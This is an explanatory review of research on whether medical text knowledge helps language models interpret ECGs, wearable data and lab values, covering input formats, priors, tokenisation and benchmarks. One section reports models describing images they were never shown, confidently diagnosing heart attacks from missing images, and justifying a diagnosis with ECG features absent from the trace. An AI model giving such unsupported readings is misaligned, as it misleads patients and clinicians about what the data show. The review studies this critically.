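# Whether medical knowledge learned from text helps language models interpret new measurement data

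## Medical text, measurement data and what transfer between them means

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of writing and then produces text. A good deal of that writing concerns medicine, and leading models now pass medical licensing examinations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). People also give these programs measurement data, meaning numbers that a laboratory, a bedside monitor or a watch has recorded from one person. Examples are a potassium level, a month of step counts and an electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity.

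Textbooks explain what medical measurements mean in general, but they do not contain a particular patient's results. Transfer occurs when knowledge learned from text helps a model interpret new measurement data. The hardest part is showing that the knowledge from text is what helped, since a model may do well for other reasons, such as general skill with number patterns or earlier contact with the same test cases. It may also write a convincing interpretation without using the data at all.

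### What medical text contains

Modern language models are neural networks, which are layers of connected nodes with an adjustable strength, or weight, on each connection. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm changes the weights to make that mistake less likely. Language models are trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For example, the right continuation of "a PR interval above 200 milliseconds indicates first-degree heart" is "block". Training on many similar sentences adjusts the weights to make "block" more likely there, without anyone entering the rule by hand.

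Language models can learn from a large amount of medical text. *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) describes a general-purpose training collection in which about 17 per cent of the material is papers and abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Specialised collections contain a larger share of medical text. *MEDITRON-70B* (2023), a medical model, was trained on 48.1 billion tokens from about 46,000 clinical guidelines, the abstracts of 16.1 million papers and the full text of 5 million more, with 1 per cent general text.

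Guidelines and papers state thresholds, units and the typical features of a disease, but they seldom include raw recordings. A paper on heart block may give the average PR interval of its patients and a picture of one ECG strip, while the thousands of voltages behind that strip stay in a data file. *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Health Learners* (Liu, McDuff and colleagues, 2023) starts from this gap, noting that vital signs, laboratory values and step counts are not easily expressed in the text that models learn from. Hospital notes are closer to patient care, and some medical models have learned from them; the 2025 review lists one collection of 200 million notes on more than 2 million patients. Even in these notes, a clinician normally writes down only the conclusion or a few key values. The gap is therefore narrower for a single blood result, which fits in a sentence, than for a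 waveform or a month of data from a watch.

### Reading and inference

On an ECG, each normal heartbeat begins with a small bump, the P wave, as the upper chambers of the heart activate. A sharp spike, the QRS complex, follows when the lower chambers activate. The PR interval, the time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, is normally 120 to 200 milliseconds (ms). An interval of 220 ms is prolonged, which suggests first-degree heart block, a slowing of the signal between the upper and lower chambers that usually causes no symptoms.

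Interpreting measurement data takes two abilities, reading and inference. Reading means getting from the raw data to a correct statement about them, such as "the PR interval is prolonged". Inference means getting from a correct statement to its medical meaning, such as "this suggests first-degree heart block". *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction but calls the two abilities perception and deduction.

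| Step | Result | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Find where the P wave and the QRS complex begin | Two points in time | The signal |
| Subtract one from the other | 220 ms | The signal, its time scale and arithmetic |
| Compare with the usual limit of 200 ms | "Prolonged" | A threshold, which textbooks state |
| Name the likely condition | First-degree heart block | Medical knowledge, which textbooks state |
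| Look for a cause | Perhaps a beta-blocker, a drug that slows this signal | Medical knowledge and the patient's drug list |

Reading ends with calling the PR interval "prolonged", which requires one fact from the textbook, the 200 ms limit. The rest of the reading depends on the signal. A common hospital format samples each of twelve leads (electrical views of the heart) 500 times a second for ten seconds, which gives 60,000 values. At that rate, an interval of 220 ms spans 110 samples, ten more than the limit. If a model places the start of the P wave ten samples too late, it measures the interval as 200 ms and misses the diagnosis, even if it has learned cardiology well.

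Finding those boundaries is hard for purpose-built software too. Xu and colleagues note that classical rule-based methods often fail on abnormal recordings. When they used code to check cardiologists' notes against the signal, some disagreements were over a QRS complex of 121 ms, where the limit was 120 ms. The code also could not check the phrase "within normal limits" when the patient's age was missing, so a correct reading can require information from outside the recording.

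Medical text clearly supplies much of what a model needs for inference. How much it helps a model read measurement data is less certain, because knowing a description of where a P wave begins is not the same as being able to find one among 60,000 numbers.

### How measurements reach a model

The simplest way to give measurement data to a language model is serialisation, which means writing the data out as text. Liu and colleagues gave PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, a list of 32 gaps between heartbeats in milliseconds, beginning 896, 1192, 592, 1024, and asked whether the rhythm was normal or atrial fibrillation, a disorder in which the heart beats irregularly. Software had already located the beats and measured the gaps, so part of the interpretation was done before the model received the data.

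Raw waveforms are much longer. *OpenTSLM* (2025), a project that adapts language models to signals, tested a ten-second, twelve-lead ECG written as digits, which came to about 80,000 tokens. Training on a single such example needed more than 100 gigabytes of memory. Small open models from the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, given signals as digits, often repeated the input or started counting. *HiMe* (2026), a health agent that runs on the user's own hardware, does not write signals out as digits for the model, because long wearable records exceed its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

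A plot is more compact than the same data written as text. In *Plots Unlock Time-Series Understanding in Multimodal Models*, Daswani, Bellaiche and colleagues (2024) gave the same data in both forms to two sizes each of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Plots did better in 38 of 42 comparisons and cut costs by up to 90 per cent. They clearly helped when the answer depended on the overall shape of the data, as in detecting a fall from motion sensors, but gave no advantage for 28 days of training load, which fit in a short table. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026) found a smaller benefit on heart recordings from the public MIT-BIH collection, where plots raised the accuracy of four models, including GPT-4o, by 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points. Resolution had a larger effect on GPT-4o, whose accuracy rose from 31 to 44 per cent as the plots went from 25 to 100 dots per inch. The PR interval illustrates why resolution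 may matter. A standard ECG print-out uses 25 millimetres per second, so the difference between intervals of 200 and 220 ms is half a millimetre, or about one pixel at 50 dots per inch.

Xu and colleagues suggest that plots help because general-purpose models have had little exposure to raw arrays of numbers. If so, part of the advantage comes from exposure to charts rather than from medical knowledge.

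Instead of digits or pictures, a language model can be given the output of an encoder, a trained component that turns the signal into vectors, the lists of numbers the model uses internally. OpenTSLM's encoder cuts the signal into short patches and converts each patch into one vector. With patches of 50 samples, 5,000 values would become 100 vectors. The language model then processes these vectors alongside the words of the prompt or accesses them through extra layers. The encoder first rescales every signal to lie between −1 and 1, which removes the units, so the developers add a sentence giving the mean, spread and time scale, without which the model could not apply any textbook threshold.

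In sorting 30-second stretches of brain activity into sleep stages, the best OpenTSLM model with an encoder trained from scratch reached an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 69.9. The best text-only model, trained on the same task with the signal written as digits, reached 9.1. This difference supports encoders as a format but is only weak evidence about transfer, since an encoder acquires its skill from labelled signals. Encoders also don't always do better. In *CLIR-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about irregular hospital measurements, Qwen models from 2026 that received the measurements as text answered 25.7 per cent correctly, and models with a direct signal input answered 24.0 per cent. The text models were much slower, with a median of 7.6 seconds per question against 0.19. The two groups used different underlying models, so the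 format may not be the only cause of these differences.

The remaining approach is to have ordinary code do the calculation and give the model only the result. In *Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents*, Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues (2024) tested Gemini Ultra 1.0 on 4,000 factual questions about synthetic wearable records, such as the average number of steps over a week. With the table pasted in as text, the model answered 22 per cent correctly. When it wrote code to compute the answer, it answered 74 per cent correctly, and an agent that could run code, inspect the output and try again answered 84 per cent correctly.

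How measurement data reaches the model still matters with later models. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *AskWearables*, tested nine models on 100 questions and found accuracy 14 points higher with summaries from fixed, tested code than with the whole record in the prompt. They had built the system themselves, and the advantage fell to about 7 points when they excluded runs that hit an output limit and one question that favoured their own rule. On answerable questions from the test set of Merrill and colleagues, models scored slightly lower with Kodathala and colleagues' system (50 per cent) than with the raw record (56 per cent).

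*The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed with this division of labour, in which one component analyses the data with code and another supplies the medical context. Such systems may serve users well, but their success cannot show that a model learned from medical text how to interpret signals, because code did much of the analysis.

### Prompts, further training and scores

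A zero-shot test gives the model a question with no solved examples of the task. In-context examples are solved cases that the tester puts in the prompt, and they don't change the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an existing model further on examples of a task or field.

The choice of method affects how much a result reveals about text. On the heartbeat question, PaLM scored 50 per cent zero-shot, the same as guessing, and 49 per cent with three in-context examples. Liu and colleagues then used prompt tuning, a lighter alternative to fine-tuning that trains a short addition to the input and leaves the model itself unchanged. Accuracy rose to 85 per cent in the 3-example condition, dropped to 75 with 10 and reached 89 with 25. The drop with more examples suggests a good deal of noise, as one would expect from about 100 test cases. A small neural network that had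 not been trained on text reached 75 per cent with the same 25-example training set. The 14-point difference is weak evidence that earlier training on text helped, though that text included web pages and computer code as well as medicine.

Accuracy can mislead when an outcome is rare. If 5 patients in 100 have a disease, a program that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time. Many medical studies therefore report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Suppose a model gives four patients risks of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the patients at 0.9 and 0.4 have the disease. Pairing each sick patient with each healthy one gives four pairs. The model ranks the sick patient higher in every pair except the one with risks of 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 3/4, or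 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Among many patients with a stated risk of 20 per cent, about one in five should have the disease. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every risk in the example does not change the patients' order, so the AUROC stays the same, but the expected number of sick patients falls from about two to about one.

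### Three senses of "new data"

"New" measurement data most often means data from a new patient, where the model has already been given the same kind of measurement from other people. Even this kind of newness has to be tested carefully. For a task that involved telling walking from running, Liu and colleagues took all their recordings from four people, so the 85 per cent accuracy they report is weak evidence of how accurate the model would be for anyone else.

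Data can also be new because they came out after the model's training ended. Testing on such data guards against leakage, where test cases or their answers appear in the training data. Researchers can also check for leakage directly by altering or disguising the test. In *Mirage*, a study of how models handle medical and other images, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) chose a base model released a year before the chest X-ray test they used. But a late publication date does not make the task unfamiliar. A blood count published last month has the same units and reference ranges as one from twenty years ago.

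In the most demanding sense, "new" data means a kind of measurement that the literature hardly describes. Textbooks give a limit for the PR interval but none for a five-second list of wrist accelerations, and a watch's "readiness" or "strain" scores follow the manufacturer's private formula. A model cannot simply recall a rule for such data, so text can help only indirectly, for instance through the knowledge that running shakes the body harder than walking. Success in interpreting a new patient's potassium level is therefore weak evidence that a model will succeed with a new sensor.

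### Plausible and supported interpretations

An interpretation is plausible if it fits medical knowledge, and supported if the data being interpreted confirm it. Someone who knows that a patient takes a beta-blocker might guess "prolonged PR interval, probably first-degree heart block" without looking at the ECG trace. The guess could be correct, and it would read the same as a finding based on careful measurement.

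Models often describe images they were never given. Asadi and colleagues asked questions in 20 categories about images that they had not supplied. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models from 2025 described visual details of the missing image in more than 60 per cent of cases on average, with no sign of doubt. The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, including ECGs, 200 times for each kind. The model reported disease far more often than normal findings, and its frequent diagnoses included a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. *Hearsay* (2026) found that such diagnoses vary with the demographic description in the prompt, which was the only information the models had about the patient. In some answers, the models wrote that the image was missing but still filled in the diagnosis field.

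High test scores are weaker evidence than they may seem that a model can read medical data. Across six image benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy when the images were removed. Asadi and colleagues then fine-tuned a small text-only model on the questions of the chest X-ray test. Without any X-rays, it beat the leading models on held-out questions, and radiologists by more than 10 per cent. These experiments show that models can use wording and background knowledge to answer questions correctly without reading the image. They do not prove that models ignore an image when they have one, and a missing image may affect a model differently from missing digits.

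Medical text gives a model knowledge it needs for sound inference, but the model can also use that knowledge to produce a convincing false reading. Asadi and colleagues propose removing the input to see whether the answers change. Step-by-step tests on heart recordings go further by comparing each claim with the signal. In one case from Xu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a heart attack from a plotted ECG, but it justified the diagnosis with "deep Q waves", a recognised sign of a heart attack that was absent from the recording.

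## What quantitative knowledge models take from medical text

A measurement is hard to interpret without other numbers. For example, when a blood test shows raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, a clinician needs to know roughly how often heart attacks raise troponin, how often other conditions do, and how common heart attacks are among similar patients. Medical papers contain many such figures, so a language model could learn them before it receives any patient's data.

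### Recalling published figures

The largest early test of such knowledge, *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical vs. Semantic Medical Knowledge* (Avnat, Levy and colleagues, 2024), used models that are now two years old. Its question set, EBMQA, contains 105,222 multiple-choice questions generated from a database of findings in more than 50,000 papers, which the company Kahun had built for its diagnostic software. In the numerical questions, the model picks the range that contains a published figure, most often the share of people with a disorder who have a certain symptom. The semantic questions leave the figure out, and the model picks, for example, the most common symptom of that disorder.

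The team analysed answers to 24,542 of the questions. GPT-4 scored 68.4 per cent on semantic questions and 56.7 on numerical ones, and Claude 3 Opus scored 68.7 and 61.3. Claude 3 chose "I do not know" for more than a third of the numerical questions, and these scores exclude those questions. Across all numerical questions, Claude 3 answered 39 per cent correctly and GPT-4 55 per cent. (The abstract gives Claude 3's numerical accuracy as 63.7 per cent, but in the results table that is the share of numerical questions it answered.)

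On a sample of 100 numerical questions, two physicians and four medical students averaged 82.3 per cent, compared with 64.3 for Claude 3 and 55.8 for GPT-4. Always choosing the most common range, regardless of the disorder, would have scored 47. The models' scores therefore reflect some knowledge of these figures, but GPT-4 beat this baseline by only about 9 points.

Some models still struggled to recall exact formulas in 2026. MedCalc-Bench is a test in which a model reads a patient description and computes one of 55 clinical scores, such as estimated kidney function. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found that GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, answered 51.9 per cent correctly from memory and 81.5 per cent when the prompt included the formula. On a quarter of the questions, its successor, GLM-4.7, scored 36.0 per cent without the formula and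 85.5 per cent with it. Both conditions used the same patients, so much of the failure came from missing or misremembered formulas. Some formulas also have several published versions, and a model could recall a valid one that differed from the one used in the test. With the formula, web search and other tools, GPT-5.2-Thinking solved 140 of 198 cases that GLM-4.6V had got wrong even when given the formula.

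The newest models still differ widely. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), which includes GPT-5.6-sol and Baichuan-M4, ten models scored between 0.121 and 0.772 on laboratory cases about kidney disease. None scored above 0.195 on 18 items about tumour markers, substances whose blood levels rise in some cancers. These are reasoning tasks, so a low score could have causes other than poor recall.

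Models' knowledge is uneven partly because they learn best what people write about most. In *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), several models were more accurate on clinical abbreviations that appeared more often with their meanings in training text (correlations of 0.56 to 0.72). AVSS ("afebrile, vital signs stable") never appeared near its meaning in two large training collections, and every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on it. A term's frequency in general training text may also differ from its frequency in hospital notes.

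The same problem can affect a model's estimates of how common diseases are. *MoBayes* (2026) tested a diagnostic system that leaves the probability calculations to a separate statistical program. The full system did almost equally well on rare and common diseases, while GPT-5.4 alone did much worse on rare ones. The paper attributes GPT-5.4's difficulty to how often diseases appear in medical text. That explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two whole systems can't separate this cause from other differences between them.

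### The direction and size of an effect

Medical text often gives the direction of a relationship, such as "smoking raises blood sugar", without its size. For *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios*, Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues (2025) wrote 99 questions about eight blood tests, including HbA1c, which measures average blood sugar over roughly three months. A third of the questions were about association, such as whether smoking is linked to higher HbA1c in older women. Another third were about intervention, such as what will happen to a 61-year-old woman's HbA1c, now 8.2, in the seven months after she quits smoking. The rest were about counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a different past, such as whether the same woman's HbA1c would still be 8.2 if she had never smoked.

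Four clinically trained raters judged the answers of OpenAI's o1 and a small Llama 3.2 model. A majority of raters accepted 45 of 66 answers about association, 60 of 66 about intervention and 54 of 66 about counterfactuals. The AUROC was 0.80 for o1 and 0.73 for Llama. Other summary figures are less dependable, since o1's specificity is 0.93 in the abstract but 0.70 in the results table.

The questions required only a direction or a yes or no. Both models predicted that the woman's HbA1c would fall, and a predicted fall of 0.1 would have received the same mark as a fall of 3. Someone interpreting her next result needs to know which is more realistic. If the result is 8.0, a person who knows only the expected direction can't tell whether it reflects a normal response to quitting, a disappointing one, or ordinary variation between tests.

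*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) gave six models a harder test, based on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. After answering each question, the model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a specified wrong option correct, and then answer the changed case. One question asked for the starting dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, for a man weighing 50 kg. The dose was 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. Asked to make 3,000 units the correct answer, MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, correctly doubled the man's weight to 100 kg.

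Only 228 of the 900 attempts to change a case so that its answer changed were valid. MedGemma succeeded in 63.3 per cent of its attempts and answered 87.1 per cent of the original questions correctly. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B was almost as accurate on the original questions, at 81.6 per cent, but succeeded in only 10.0 per cent of its attempts. In 385 of the 672 failures, the change was reasonable but did not alter the answer. For example, GPT-4o mini tried to alter the answer to a question about bowel disease by changing the patient from male to female.

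These results suggest that a model can give the right answer without being able to identify which facts the answer depends on. The exact rate is less certain, because GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, also judged whether most of the changes were plausible, and no clinician checked its judgements. The target was the first option that differed from the model's original answer, so for some questions there may have been no small change that would make the target correct. However, MedGemma's success rate suggests that the task was possible for most questions.

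### How values spread across a population

Interpreting a result also requires a sense of how values vary between people. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models have this, using ten large US datasets, four of them health surveys. They asked the models for probabilities within groups, such as the chance that a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana, and compared the answers with the surveys. Some tasks specified one characteristic of the group and others two to five.

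A score of 100 means the model's answers match the survey as closely as sampling error allows, and 0 means they are no better than a simple guess. Suppose 12 per cent of a group have diabetes. The best simple guess is that nobody does, which is off by 12 points. An estimate of 20 per cent is off by 8 points and scores 100 × (1 − 8/12), or about 33.

The best open models averaged 41 on tasks with one characteristic and 33 on those with more. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on a set of 63 harder tasks, but no model clearly beat the score of 46 that would come from giving every group the overall population average. The comparison slightly favors this baseline, because it uses the true average, which the models had to estimate. Still, the result suggests the models had learned little about how risk differs between groups, which is the information a person asking about their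 own risk needs.

Later models also underestimate the uncertainty in their estimates. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 400 population statistics. For each one, the model gave an estimate and a range that should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. The ranges contained it between 9 and 44 per cent of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Larger models gave better estimates. The typical error was about 23 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 90 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve the results.

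Models were particularly weak on health statistics. On questions from NHANES, a US survey that combines interviews with physical examinations and blood tests, the median estimate was 18.0 per cent when the true median was 40.3. Web search made estimates worse overall in Hobor and colleagues' small trial, and GPT-4.1 still scored zero with it on all 11 tasks where Plečko and colleagues tried it. A likely reason is that most of these figures are not on any web page and have to be computed from the survey data.

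### Text knowledge as a prior

Rough knowledge can still be useful when data are scarce. One theory is that text could help models interpret measurement data by supplying a prior, which the data then correct. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that describes what one believes about a quantity before seeing the data, and its standard deviation describes how uncertain that belief is.

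Suppose researchers want to know how much a blood marker raises a symptom score. From the literature, a model expects an effect of 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The researchers' own patients show an effect of only 0.1. The best combination is a weighted average, in which each source counts in proportion to one divided by its squared uncertainty:

weight of the prior = (1/0.5²) ÷ (1/0.5² + 1/SE²)

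SE is the standard error, the uncertainty of the estimate from the patients. With 10 patients it is 1.0, so the prior has a weight of 4 and the data have a weight of 1, which makes the prior's share 80 per cent. With 1,000 patients the standard error is 0.1, so the data have a weight of 100 and the prior's share falls to about 4 per cent.

| Patients | Standard error | Weight of prior (SD 0.5) | Combined estimate | Weight if the model states SD 0.1 | Combined estimate |
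|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 80% | 0.50 | 99% | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.12 | 50% | 0.35 |

The last two columns show the effect of overconfidence. If the model's stated uncertainty is 0.1 but its real uncertainty is 0.5, the prior still has half the weight after 1,000 patients, and the estimate stays far too high if the true effect is close to 0.1. This degree of overconfidence is realistic. A 95 per cent range based on the stated 0.1 would contain the true value only about 30 per cent of the time, which is within the span that Hobor and colleagues measured.

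Priors from language models partly fit this theory. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for priors on 178 statistics computed from public datasets, such as the average weight of adults with diabetes who take medication for depression. They then combined each prior with a few records from the dataset and compared the result with an estimate that started from no knowledge. On NHANES, o4-mini's prior improved the estimate in 70 per cent of cases with 5 records, 57 per cent with 20 and 50 per cent with 30. Averaged over all subject areas and models, a prior was about as informative as five records.

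The benefit did not fade on company finance data, where o4-mini's prior helped in 70 per cent of cases with 5 records and 82 per cent with 30. Company funding varies enormously, so 30 records may still give a poor estimate of the average, and a prior could stay useful for longer. The formula depends on the uncertainty of the data, which the number of records indicates only roughly.

The most direct evidence on new medical measurements comes from *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024), which studied urinary infections in people with dementia. The researchers had daily data from sensors in the homes of 78 people, and urine tests that confirmed or ruled out an infection on 371 days. To predict infections, they used a linear model, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results. They described the task to a language model in 100 wordings and each time asked for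 its best guess of every weight and the uncertainty of that guess. The combined guesses became the prior for the linear model.

Priors from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-R1-32B all improved accuracy at every amount of training data. With about 15 labelled days, the linear model with these priors was as accurate as one without them became 220 days later in the study. The dataset was private, so leakage into the language models' training data is unlikely to explain the improvement. GPT-3.5-turbo had also linked night-time waking and bathroom use to infection before the researchers supplied those facts. This is good evidence that knowledge from text can help with measurements that textbooks hardly describe, though it comes from one small group of patients. The benefit also depended on the model and the task. On a public heart disease dataset, GPT-3.5-turbo's prior was no better than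 an uninformative one.

In that experiment, the linear model interpreted the sensor records, and the language models did not. When Capstick and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo make predictions directly, its predictions implied weights that differed from the ones it had given when asked, and many of the implied weights were close to zero. The model therefore seems to have had useful knowledge that it did not apply. They also put solved cases in the prompt and checked whether the model revised its predictions according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief. It came close on only one of the public datasets.

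Other early tests suggest that combining knowledge with evidence is a separate difficulty. *ChatGPT and post-test probability* (Weisenthal, 2023) found that ChatGPT made more errors with Bayes' rule when the variables had medical names, such as Covid and cough, than when they were plain letters. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), o1-preview, a newer model built for reasoning, was only about as good as GPT-4 at estimating the probability of a disease before and after a test, though the comparison used just five cases. A small-sample clinical experiment, discussed with the tests that hide the medical meaning of the numbers, examines more directly whether a model's medical knowledge helps most when data are scarce.

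### How models split numbers into tokens

Weak numerical knowledge might also come from the way models process numbers. A model receives text as tokens, and each token starts as an arbitrary code that doesn't indicate a number's size. Some models give every digit its own token, while others group up to three digits. With groups of three, a gap of 896 ms between heartbeats is one token, but 1024 becomes "102" and "4". Decimals cause a similar difficulty, since a blood pH of 7.35 is lower than 7.4 even though the "35" after the decimal point is a larger number than the "4". The model has to learn from examples how such pieces combine into a magnitude, and it may learn this imperfectly for numbers that are rare in text.

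Avnat and colleagues found that both of their models did worse on numerical questions. They give tokenisation as a reason to expect this, but they did not vary the tokenisation, and the result has a simpler explanation. A paper's exact figure for how often a symptom occurs may be in only a few documents, while many more describe the symptom as common. The models also only had to pick one of a few ranges, which requires little precision.

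The results on clinical formulas support the same conclusion. When Krohn-Grimberghe added the formula to the prompt, GLM-4.6V's accuracy rose by 30 points, even though the patient's numbers were split into the same tokens. Tokenisation can't explain that part of the failure. Most of the remaining errors were wrong values taken from the patient description and imprecise arithmetic. Tokenisation could explain some of the imprecise arithmetic, though long calculations are difficult for other reasons too. GLM-4.6V could also run code, which may have hidden some arithmetic mistakes.

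Daswani and colleagues found that models often do better with plots than with digits. This is also consistent with tokenisation obscuring the size of numbers, but plots may help because they shorten the input and show its overall shape. Training the same model twice on the same text, changing only how it splits numbers, would isolate the effect of tokenisation. Without such a comparison, tokenisation is a plausible contributor to errors with medical numbers, but the evidence is stronger for missing knowledge.

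### What question-answering can show about interpreting data

Good answers to medical questions are evidence that a model has knowledge it could use for inference, but weaker evidence of how it reaches a conclusion. *Counting Clues* (Jia, Pu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that picks a diagnosis by counting words. For each exam question, GPT-4o extracted five clues, such as "double vision" and "drooping eyelid". The program then counted how often each possible diagnosis appeared near each clue in a large collection of text, adjusted for how common the diagnosis was overall, and chose the one with the highest score.

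On 719 diagnosis questions with five options each, the program scored 46.7 per cent, and OLMo 7B, a language model trained on the same text, scored 44.1 per cent. Both were right on 24.8 per cent of the questions, compared with the 20.6 per cent expected if their correct answers were unrelated, so OLMo was probably not just reproducing the counts. Still, the program's result shows that a score at this level requires no medical reasoning. Current models score far higher on such exams, and simple counting could explain only part of their success.

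Exam questions that contain measurements may not depend on them. The bowel disease case that Purkayastha and colleagues used gives a white cell count of 14,800 and a raised marker of inflammation. It also describes a scan showing patches of thickened bowel separated by normal stretches. This pattern points to Crohn's disease, so a model could answer correctly without using either laboratory value.

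A model with poor recall may still interpret data well, because laboratory reports usually print the normal range beside each result and software can supply a formula. Recall questions also leave out arithmetic on patient records. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) tests this skill with vital signs.

The heparin question comes closer to testing interpretation, because doubling the patient's weight doubles the correct dose. But the weight appears in a sentence, with its unit, next to the other values the calculation needs. In a hospital record, the model would first have to find the right weight among several entries, perhaps in different units and from different dates.

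## Tests of retrieving, comparing and counting patient measurements

To apply a dosing formula to a hospital record, a model must first find the patient's current weight. To judge whether a patient is getting worse, it may need to find when blood pressure first fell below a limit or count how often the heart beat too fast. These tasks involve reading the record rather than drawing inferences from it. They need little medical knowledge, so success is not evidence that knowledge learned from text helps the model interpret measurements. Failure matters more, because any inference that follows will start from a false statement about the patient.

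### Four operations on one record

*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* describes ClinicNumRobBench, a benchmark published in April 2026 that tests four such operations separately. The researchers sampled 200 patients, each with 1 to 50 sets of vital signs, from MIMIC-IV, a widely used collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Software filled 42 question templates with times, thresholds and vital-sign names, then computed the correct answers from the original table. The researchers report a total of 1,624 questions, but their counts for the four operations add up to 1,424.

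A made-up record with five entries shows what the questions involve.

| Time | Heart rate (beats per minute) | Blood pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 84 | 124/78 |
| 10:00 | 96 | 102/66 |
| 12:00 | 108 | 88/58 |
| 14:00 | 118 | 84/55 |
| 16:00 | 100 | 90/60 |

- **Retrieval:** What was the heart rate at 12:00? The answer is 108.
- **Arithmetic:** What was the mean arterial pressure at 14:00, to one decimal place? This is the lower blood pressure plus a third of the gap between the two, so 55 + (84 − 55)/3 = 64.7.
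- **Comparison:** When did the upper blood pressure first drop below 90? The answer is 12:00. The lowest value came later, at 14:00, and the value at 16:00 is exactly 90, which is not below the limit.
- **Counting:** How many entries have a shock index above 0.7? The shock index is the heart rate divided by the upper blood pressure. The five values are 0.68, 0.94, 1.23, 1.40 and 1.11, so the answer is 4.

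Counting is difficult because a mistake on any entry can change the total. If a model handled each entry correctly 98 per cent of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would process a 20-entry record without a mistake only 67 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰).

Each question came with the same measurements written in three ways. The structured version is a list of labelled fields, like an export from a hospital database. The fixed version uses the same sentence template for every entry. For the note-style version, the researchers took sentences from 2,300 real patient notes and replaced the numbers with values from the table, so the wording, abbreviations and units vary between entries.

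The researchers asked 17 models to reason step by step and then give a short final answer, which had to match the correct one exactly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the stronger models. Qwen3 8B is a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the researchers ran it in its reasoning mode.

| Model | Record | Retrieval | Arithmetic | Comparison | Counting |
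|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Structured | 100 | 97.33 | 86.67 | 78.61 |
| GPT-5 | Note-style | 98.75 | 93.5 | 72.22 | 62.19 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Structured | 100 | 96.67 | 95.30 | 82.59 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Note-style | 96.25 | 92.50 | 83.03 | 71.64 |
| Qwen3 8B | Structured | 100 | 97.17 | 94.33 | 76.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | Note-style | 87.92 | 94.33 | 77.28 | 63.18 |

GPT-5 could almost always find a single value, but it miscounted more than a third of the time when given note-style records. It also did worse at comparing and counting than GPT-4.1-mini, an older, smaller model. This result is surprising enough to raise doubts about some of the questions.

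The detailed comparison scores strengthen those doubts. On structured records, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 8B almost always found when a vital sign first crossed a threshold. Both models scored 89.58 per cent on questions about when it was highest and 92.71 per cent on questions about when it was lowest. Two unrelated models are unlikely to miss the same number of questions by chance, so some of these questions may be ambiguous. For example, if a heart rate peaks at 118 twice, both times are correct but the test accepts only one. Counting questions have a similar problem with definitions. In the made-up record, two entries show tachycardia, a fast heart rate, if the limit is "above 100", and three do if it is "100 or above".

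GPT-5's scores on structured records may therefore understate its ability. Ambiguous questions do not explain why its scores fell on note-style records, because the questions and correct answers were the same for both formats.

### Abbreviations and missing units

The researchers changed the fixed sentence one feature at a time and repeated the counting questions to find out which features of the notes caused errors. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, scored 43.8 per cent with the full sentence. Its score fell to 33.3 per cent with abbreviations such as "HR" for heart rate, 39.8 per cent without units, and 30.8 per cent with both changes. Changing the punctuation or the order of the vital signs usually had less effect.

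This is probably because names and units help a model match each number to the right vital sign. In a line of bare numbers, 98 could be a heart rate, an oxygen saturation or a blood pressure. A percentage sign or the full words "oxygen saturation" would show which one it is.

Stronger models were less sensitive to these changes. GPT-4.1-mini lost only 3 points when records had both abbreviations and missing units, but about 10 points on note-style records, so most of the larger drop must have another cause. One possible cause is length, because the note-style records average 1,480 tokens and the fixed version only 551. Another is errors in the records. The researchers checked 100 samples of the note-style text and found that 96 had the right values in the right places. If each sample was a single entry, about a third of ten-entry records would contain at least one mistake.

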